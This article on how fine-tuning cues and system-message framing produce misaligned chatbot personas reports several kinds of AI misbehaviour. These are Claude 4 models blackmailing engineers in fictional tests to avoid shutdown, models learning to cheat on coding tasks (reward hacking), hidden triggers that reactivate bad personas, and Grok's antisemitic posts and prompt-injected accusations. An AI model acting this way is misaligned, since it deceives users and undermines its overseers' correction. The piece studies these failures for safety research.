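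Models trained on insecure code that users had requested for a class seemed safe in 2025. When they were retested with prompts that mentioned preparing class materials and a legitimate purpose, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, some of them openly sexist. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time.

### Inoculation prompting

Developers can also change the prompts in the training data and leave the bad answers as they are. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added a system message asking for the unwanted behaviour to each training example, then tested the model without it. In a simple case, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training message was "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English in the test.

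Fine-tuning with the system message "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated the emergent misalignment that three datasets otherwise caused. Tan and colleagues think this works because the message makes the bad answers less surprising, so the model has to change less overall to fit them. They also noticed that some system messages, such as one telling the model that it writes insecure code, could still bring the misalignment back.

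Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless system messages could also trigger misaligned answers. They inoculated GPT-4.1 with the "malicious, evil" message while training it on insecure code. The model later gave many misaligned answers when the system message described it as a "maximally truth-seeking AI" or a direct, honest assistant. A message that encouraged it to be politically incorrect had an especially strong effect. None of these messages produced misaligned answers in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version fine-tuned on secure code.

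Another test used a dataset of 3,000 harmless examples and 90 questions whose answers fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 questions all ask for the answer in an unusual format. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on this data without inoculation gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers when a prompt asked for that format.

Dubiński and colleagues inoculated ten models with the system message "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With the format but no system message, four of the ten never identified as Hitler and three did so in at most 1% of answers. With the inoculation message, the rate was close to 100%. It was also substantial with "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even with "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Rates varied greatly between training runs, ranging from 0% to 90% for the message about being funny.

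Even in models trained without inoculation, the message about being funny raised the rate from 31% to 69%, so inoculation did not cause all of this sensitivity. A different inoculation message, about answering personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might, completely suppressed the Hitler persona in ordinary use. Only that message and close paraphrases brought it back.

Training on *on-policy* data, meaning answers written by the model being trained, can weaken the later effect of an inoculation message. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation message that asked for them. If another model had written the answers, GPT-4.1 later gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 21.6% of the time when prompted with the same message. If GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was 11.6%, and messages with similar or opposite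 meanings no longer had any effect. On-policy data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

The other change was to include the reasoning that led to each answer. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under the inoculation message was 18.4% after training on answers that Qwen had written without reasoning, and 3.1% after training on answers with full reasoning traces. The traces account for only part of this drop, because the rate was 6.3% after training on the answers from the reasoning runs with the reasoning deleted. The traces may help because they contain an innocent explanation for the wrong answer, for example that the user asked for it as a game.

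### When clean data makes the problem worse

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that harmless data can also strengthen a cue. They fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 970 examples. In the bad examples, an assistant cheated on the stated grading criterion under an inoculation message that told it to care only about passing. When all 970 examples were bad, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under the inoculation message, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. When only 20% were bad and the rest were normal answers to similar tasks under an ordinary system message, the rate was 15.7% under the inoculation message and 4.5% under the ordinary one.

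A fifth as many bad examples thus did more harm. This is probably because the message and the kind of task always occur together in a dataset of only bad examples, so the behaviour could be linked to either. Clean examples of the same tasks show that it is linked to the message.

Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model. The share of the trait that a fine-tuned model shows when the cue is present is

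L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀)).

Here *nₚ* is the number of bad examples, *n꜀* is the number of clean ones, and *q* is how closely the clean tasks resemble the bad ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the cue, respectively. With illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and with 5,000 bad examples, *L* is about 3% without clean data and about 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples.

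An experiment with the same numbers of examples gave a similar result. The "bad" examples were lists of numbers for a user called Michael, written by a copy of Qwen3-8B instructed to answer in German. A model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, it answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. The close agreement with the formula is not strong evidence for it, because Clarke and colleagues chose its constants only for illustration.

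Clean data raised misalignment under the inoculation message only when it resembled the bad data. When maths problems replaced the clean examples in the cheating experiment, misalignment under that message was 6.0%, no higher than with bad data alone. The study used small language models, and the misalignment figures come from the point in each training run where the rate was highest.

### How a learned cue differs from an ordinary frame

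A conspiracist thread title brings out a persona that fits its meaning, but after fine-tuning, a cue can bring out a persona unrelated to its meaning. For example, a request for a Python string can bring out a sexist or criminal persona. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters can bring out a Hitler persona, even though it should, if anything, make one less likely. These cues work because they resemble prompts that were paired with bad answers in the training data.

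Exact wording can matter more than meaning. In one experiment in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), the unwanted behaviour was writing in capitals. The inoculation message later produced a score of 90.6 out of 100 for capitals, while other requests for capitals produced 14.0. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that a negated version of the inoculation message often still triggered the bad behaviour, though how strongly varied between training runs.

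The fish recipes are an intermediate case. The model reacted to the general subject of the sea, not just to the word "fish", so the cue's meaning still mattered, but that meaning matched the training examples rather than the character that appeared.

A tester can distinguish a learned cue from an ordinary frame by giving the same prompt to the original model, before fine-tuning. If the original model also changes its answers, the prompt works at least partly through its ordinary meaning. If only the fine-tuned model changes its answers, the cue comes from fine-tuning. Outsiders can rarely run this test on a commercial chatbot because companies seldom release the earlier version.

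### Why standard tests can miss it

Safety tests usually ask ordinary questions, and a tester who doesn't know what was wrong with the training data is unlikely to guess the cue. Suppose a cue appears in one of every 1,000 test prompts and leads to a misaligned answer 22% of the time. The tester would see about one misaligned answer in 4,500 and might dismiss it as a fluke. Tests for emergent misalignment also typically use only a few questions, from fewer than ten to around fifty, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

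General knowledge tests don't help much either. The GPT-4o trained on poisonous fish recipes scored as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, as long as the questions didn't mention fish or the sea. Testing the bad examples separately can also fail. Clarke and colleagues' examples did little harm until the researchers mixed them with clean ones.

Looking inside the model may give an earlier warning of misalignment than testing its answers. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which their test questions still showed no misalignment. But they already knew which feature to watch, and a different kind of bad data could activate a different one.

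Developers can also try to prevent a cue from forming. *ContextLift* (2026) describes a method that adds examples of good behaviour with a sentence about the situation before the request. These sentences don't have to come from the suspect data. Sentences from everyday chats provided about three quarters of the method's extra benefit over examples without such sentences, but misalignment rates were still 6.0% to 22.3% on three datasets. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the inoculation message with a learned label that typed text mostly can't imitate. This worked on some cheating tasks but failed on others.

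### Evidence from production models

The experiments so far fine-tuned models on data that researchers deliberately made bad, mostly at small scale. Companies train their chatbots on far more varied data and rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so the percentages don't apply to released models.

The closest evidence comes from Anthropic, where Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models in some of the company's real coding environments in 2025. The models learned to cheat and became broadly misaligned. Safety training on chats then removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic tasks, in which a model acts by using tools. Inoculation prompting reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic began using it to train Claude. Dubiński and colleagues point out that the tests didn't include the inoculation message, so they don't show whether a similar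 message could bring the behaviour back.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the study with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Most of the models learned to cheat, but the broader misalignment was inconsistent, so cheating in training doesn't always lead to a malicious persona. One of the worst models had an overall misalignment score of 12.8%, mainly because it framed a colleague in 65% of the runs of a single test.

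Released models have shown a related gap between chat and agentic settings. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of chats without tools, and the good behaviour it taught did not carry over to agentic settings. In a related test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about fictional AIs. If so, this was closer to an ordinary framing effect than to a cue learned from bad data.

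To reduce misalignment, Anthropic first trained the model on scenarios similar to the test. This lowered misalignment on that test but did not improve results on separate tests, so it mainly made the problem harder to see. Training the model to give users thoughtful advice about their own ethical dilemmas worked better, even though those conversations looked nothing like the test.

Accidental cues are common in production models, but the known ones mostly cause odd mistakes. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find such cues in models from several companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers. GPT-5.1 replied with computer code to a list of everyday suggestions that began with "if". Many of the failures still occurred when the prompt was reworded. The search looked for prompts that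 cause failures, so it doesn't show how often users encounter these failures.

A trained habit can also spread beyond its cue. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing use of goblin metaphors to the training for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded them. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The reward applied only under the Nerdy system message, yet during training the habit grew by nearly the same proportion without that message. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and had also picked up the habit.

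## What framing has done in public chatbots

Incidents in public chatbots are harder to interpret than experiments because operators change several things at once, users try to provoke the model, and people share the worst replies. The best-documented cases involve Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok answers users publicly on the social network X, and xAI has published explanations of several failures.

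### Grok before July 2025

Changes to Grok's system message had already caused two scandals in 2025. In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had added it without asking for confirmation, according to Fortune (2025).

On May 14, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about the organised killing of white people, in replies on unrelated subjects. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system message and restored the earlier version. xAI also published Grok's system messages on GitHub and promised checks to prevent unreviewed changes.

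### The July episode in order

On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly", after weeks of complaining that it was "parroting legacy media". That weekend, xAI added two instructions to the published system message. According to PolitiFact, one told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and the other told it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. The second instruction, as quoted by The Decoder, required those claims to be "well substantiated". By July 6, Grok was blaming "Jewish executives" for the politics of Hollywood films.

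At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated the code that feeds instructions to the Grok account on X, and the update restored old instructions. On July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", a villain in a 1992 video game. In a post quoted by CBS News, it named a woman in a screenshot and said she had celebrated the deaths of white children in the Texas floods. It then used a far-right catchphrase to suggest that her Jewish-sounding surname was part of a pattern. When users asked about the catchphrase, Grok explained it and partly defended it. The name belonged to a troll account on X, and the woman in the picture was someone else.

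The update ran for 16 hours, according to xAI, so it ended at about 3 p.m. on July 8. xAI deleted some of the posts but left others up. That night it removed the "politically incorrect" instruction, and for a time Grok replied only with images. Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

xAI apologised late on July 11 in a statement quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The company said it had removed the old code and restructured the whole system, and that it was publishing the new system message.

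### Which instructions were to blame

xAI's statement says that its engineers found the cause through "ablations", which means removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour changes. They blamed three instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "Reflect that in your response". The last told it to reply "just like a human", to be engaging and not to repeat information from the post.

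Grok's instruction to reflect the tone of a post is the clearest case of a framing effect. A hateful post is normally weak evidence of who will answer it, because people also ask the Assistant about hateful posts. Once the operator uses the system message to tell the model to match the post, the post becomes a sample of the voice the operator wants. The instruction covers only tone, context and language, but in the training text a hateful tone usually goes with hateful beliefs, so the model can adopt those beliefs too. According to xAI, Grok prioritized earlier posts in the thread over refusing, and reinforced any hate speech already there.

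The ban on repetition may have made this worse, although xAI doesn't say so. A reply that agrees with an extremist post without repeating it has to add something, and a more extreme claim is easy to add.

Removing one instruction at a time is a sound method, and the timing supports xAI's account, since the worst posts appeared within a day of the update. But xAI didn't publish how many threads it tested or how often Grok failed with and without each instruction. The method can also mislead when instructions work together. In a hypothetical case where 0.1% of replies are extremist with either of two instructions alone and 5% with both, removing either one would appear to solve the problem, so each would look like the sole cause.

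xAI didn't blame the "politically incorrect" instruction it had removed on July 8. The Decoder reported that Grok 4, which xAI launched the next day, soon had a similar permission in its system message. No outbreak on the same scale followed. This suggests that the permission wasn't enough by itself to cause the outbreak, though the evidence is weak because Grok 4 is a different model. The old instructions can't explain everything either, because the remarks about Hollywood came before the July 7 update.

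Musk's explanation that users had manipulated Grok is also incomplete. Users did provoke it, but Engadget notes that some replies contained Nazi references nobody had asked for.

Outsiders could not have identified the cause from the published system messages. The software developer Simon Willison searched their history and did not find the instruction to "tell it like it is", so anyone who relied on the published text would have blamed the new instructions they could see. Outsiders also cannot repeat xAI's tests, because they would need the old code and the version of Grok that ran it, which xAI has since withdrawn.

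### What training and web searches added

xAI blamed the instructions and not the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* (2025). On July 12, Musk gave a different account. In a post that Maginative (2025) reproduces, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's politics with the system message, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, made a related point in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Hall was not surprised by the toxic replies, because chatbots learn from unfiltered online text and don't precisely understand their system messages.

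These explanations are compatible because the instructions and the thread can make an extremist voice more likely, while training determines the content of that voice and how much evidence it takes for the model to adopt it. With better post-training, the same instructions might have made the model merely rude. GPT-5.2, for example, usually argued against conspiracy theories even when its system message told it to promote them.

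xAI's account implies that deleting a few sentences would fix the problem, while Musk's implies that a new model has to be trained. Both accounts also suited the people who gave them. An accident in old code is less embarrassing than a deliberate choice, and Musk promised in the same post that xAI's next foundation model would be much better. Neither account came with data that would let others judge how much each cause contributed.

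Web searches caused a second problem. According to an xAI statement that Willison quotes, Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the meme about "MechaHitler". The newer model thus treated web pages about Grok's July posts as information about its own identity. Search can't explain why Grok first used the name, because the meme came afterwards.

Grok 4 also looked up Musk's opinions before answering some controversial questions, although its system message didn't tell it to. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and looked for the views of its company or owner instead. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025), however, describes the searches as more revealing than the antisemitic posts. Even if xAI's explanation is right, the effect on the user is much the same as that of a hidden instruction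 to follow Musk. xAI responded by adding a line to the system message saying that responses must come from Grok's "independent analysis".

### Conspiracist and partisan personas as products

In July 2025, US lawmakers wrote to xAI about Grok's antisemitic posts. *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, asks about versions of Grok in which such comments would be "a feature rather than a bug", such as a "conspiracy" version.

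The following month, Grok's website exposed the system messages for several of its personas, including a "crazy conspiracist". The message described a character that had a wild voice, spent a lot of time on the message board 4chan, watched videos from the conspiracist broadcaster Infowars, and sincerely believed its theories. It also instructed the character to keep the user engaged with follow-up questions. In the terms used for source labels, the message specified a register, a set of beliefs and the sources that people with those beliefs read.

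A user who picks such a character knows it is a performance, so it is less deceptive than a hidden slant. The instruction to keep the user engaged is harder to defend, because someone who half believes the theories may keep chatting to hear more of them and stop treating them as a joke.

Other companies present the slant as honesty. In 2024, users got Gab's chatbot Arya to reveal its system message, which included instructions to be unbiased but also to believe that the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated and that climate change is a scam. Similar instructions may explain Arya's many high-risk replies in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's tests. In *Uncensored AI*, Thomas and Schumann (2026) reported for Euronews that conservative influencers were using an "alternative" chatbot to spread disinformation about Europe while more people were turning to AI to check facts.

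Users can't tell from the word "uncensored" whether a chatbot's developer removed the model's refusals, wrote a partisan system message or trained the model on partisan text. Removing refusals wouldn't by itself make a model argue for one side, so a model changed only in that way should treat conspiracy theories popular on the left and on the right alike. A user could get some idea of what the developer did by asking the chatbot about both kinds.

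GPT-4chan got its voice from training. In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open model with 6 billion parameters on more than three years of posts from 4chan's politics board. He then used bots running the model to post about 15,000 messages on the same board in one day. The model sounded like the board without a persona prompt, so deleting an instruction would not have changed its voice. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, stopped people from downloading it. In Grok's case, xAI could end most of the behaviour within a day by changing the text around the model, but the problem had also arisen because that text was so easy to change.

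### A forum for AI agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents, opened in January 2026. People could read it, while their agents wrote the posts and comments. Within days, agents were discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion about lobsters and calling for the end of humanity. Some readers took this as a sign of what AI systems do when humans leave them alone.

An agent's owner could write a file describing its character, tell it what to post or use its account directly. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of roughly 88 each. It also found that the site had no way to check whether an agent or a human had written a post.

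Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. Many of the agents ran on software that woke them at regular intervals to check the site. An agent acting by itself should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while an owner's instructions would disturb the pattern. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their average:

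CV = σ ÷ μ.

The value is 0 when every gap is exactly four hours. It is about 1.06 for gaps of one, one and ten hours, which also average four hours.

Li traced six viral stories to the accounts that started them and found that none came from a clearly autonomous agent. Three came from accounts with the irregular timing typical of human involvement, one from an account with a mixed pattern, and two from accounts with too few posts to judge. Li also found that four accounts had written roughly a third of all comments, so the volume of activity was a poor measure of how many agents had joined in.

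However, the timing of posts can't show who was responsible for their content. An owner might write a character file for a prophet and then leave the agent to post every four hours, so its posts would look autonomous even though the owner had chosen the persona. An owner might also wake an agent at an odd time and let it choose the subject.

The site itself was also a strong frame. Its design presented the models as AIs talking to other AIs, a common situation in science fiction, and each strange post became context for the next agent. In laboratory tests, long discussions about the nature of AI had already moved chat models away from the Assistant persona. So the models may have written much of the strange wording themselves, even where an owner had raised the subject.

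The available evidence doesn't show how much each cause contributes. To estimate this, researchers could run copies of the same model on a private forum for AI agents, some with their owners' character files and others with blank ones. A second forum could present the agents as members of a gardening club. If agents with blank files founded religions only on the AI forum, the setting would be the cause.

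### One edit reaches every user

One sentence in the system message can change a chatbot's persona for every user within minutes, whereas changing it through training takes time and many examples. Problems with Grok's instructions became public three times in five months, and xAI described two of them as unauthorised changes.

A less dramatic change may go unnoticed. The New York Times asked different versions of Grok whether the political left or right had been more violent in the US since 2016. Before the July 2025 updates, Grok said it couldn't answer without more data. Afterwards, it said the left had been more violent.

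xAI's main response was to publish its instructions. xAI keeps a public collection of system messages for both the Grok assistant and the account on X, and the company says that users should be able to see what it asks Grok to do. Willison supports publication but pointed out that xAI updated the collection by hand, and recommended updating it automatically whenever a new system message goes live. The lawmakers wanted to know which checks xAI had introduced after May and whether it had followed a different process in July.

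Automatically publishing everything that the software added to the context would have revealed the old instructions on July 7. Somebody would still have had to read them and recognise the danger, and "Reflect that in your response" looks like ordinary advice about manners. Regular audits of Grok's answers might also have caught the change.

### Posts, profiles and web pages

Operators can review their own instructions, but not every text that enters the context later, such as the posts a bot reads on a social network. In September 2025, Grok falsely identified a Canadian man as the killer of the activist Charlie Kirk, repeating a claim from an account that impersonated a television station. The man was harassed so much that he deleted his account.

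In August 2026, users got Grok to post a false accusation that Musk viewed child sexual abuse material, along with a call to assassinate him. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) explains that Grok was repeating text from users' profiles. Prompt injection means placing text where a model will read it in order to control what the model does. Copying a profile doesn't require a new persona, so the incident is not evidence that Grok adopted an extremist character. But other people on X saw the words under Grok's name and may not have known where they came from.

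The "glitch" in the headline was Grok's own explanation. InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026) reports that when users asked the chatbot about its posts, it described them as a system error without any factual basis. That explanation fits the other reports, but a model generally has no record of why it produced an earlier reply, and any explanation it gives is another prediction from the context. When Grok gave users a reason for its brief suspension from X in August 2025, Musk replied that it didn't actually know why.

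Training models to ignore instructions in quoted text helps against commands but less against framing, because a thread full of hateful posts can frame a prompt without containing a command. A bot could ignore profiles and read only the post that mentions it, but it would then misunderstand many ordinary conversations.

### What tests before release can miss

A developer can test only a small share of the possible frames. *IssueBench* has nearly 2.5 million prompts but covers only requests for writing. A bot on X also responds to different threads, profiles, images and search results, and its earlier replies become part of the context for later ones.

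Tests can also miss rare failures. If a developer runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no extremist reply, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a bot that writes 50,000 replies a day would produce about 50 extremist ones. When one user finds a frame that produces extremist replies, others copy it, so the rate in use can quickly rise above the rate in the tests.

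The lawmakers asked xAI whether its tests before the May and July updates had shown any warning signs. Even a thorough test of the model might have missed the July failure, because the old instructions came from code between X and the model, and a tester who used the published system message wouldn't have included them. A better approach is to test the complete product after every change, including changes to the surrounding code, on a fixed set of real threads that includes hateful ones.

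Operators can also release a change to a small share of users first. With the invented figures above, a failure rate of 0.5% would produce 250 extremist replies a day across the whole service. If only 1% of replies used the new instructions, there would be two or three a day, enough to notice if someone is checking.

### What refusals and filters block

After the July posts, xAI said it had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok posts it, but did not describe the steps. Such a filter works whatever caused the bad reply, but it also blocks some useful replies. For example, a user may want to know what an antisemitic catchphrase means, and a good explanation has to mention the phrase and the prejudice behind it. Moderators, teachers and novelists may need similar text.

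Even an accurate filter can block far more legitimate replies than harmful ones, because most users mean no harm. Suppose 100 of 100,000 replies are hateful, and a filter stops 90% of those and wrongly stops 2% of the rest. It blocks 90 hateful replies and 1,998 harmless ones, or about 22 harmless replies for each hateful one. A more lenient filter would annoy fewer people but let more hateful replies appear in public.

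Activation capping involves a similar trade-off. Developers also can't ban every departure from the Assistant persona, because their own rules allow persuasive writing and fiction on request.

Operators can reduce this conflict by treating public and private replies differently. A novelist who wants a convincing bigot can get the text in a private chat, where the request supplies the context. There is less reason for a bot to play a bigot under its own name in a public thread, where strangers who see only the reply cannot tell that it is playing a part. This approach would not protect a private user who comes to believe the character, or stop anyone from posting a private reply publicly.
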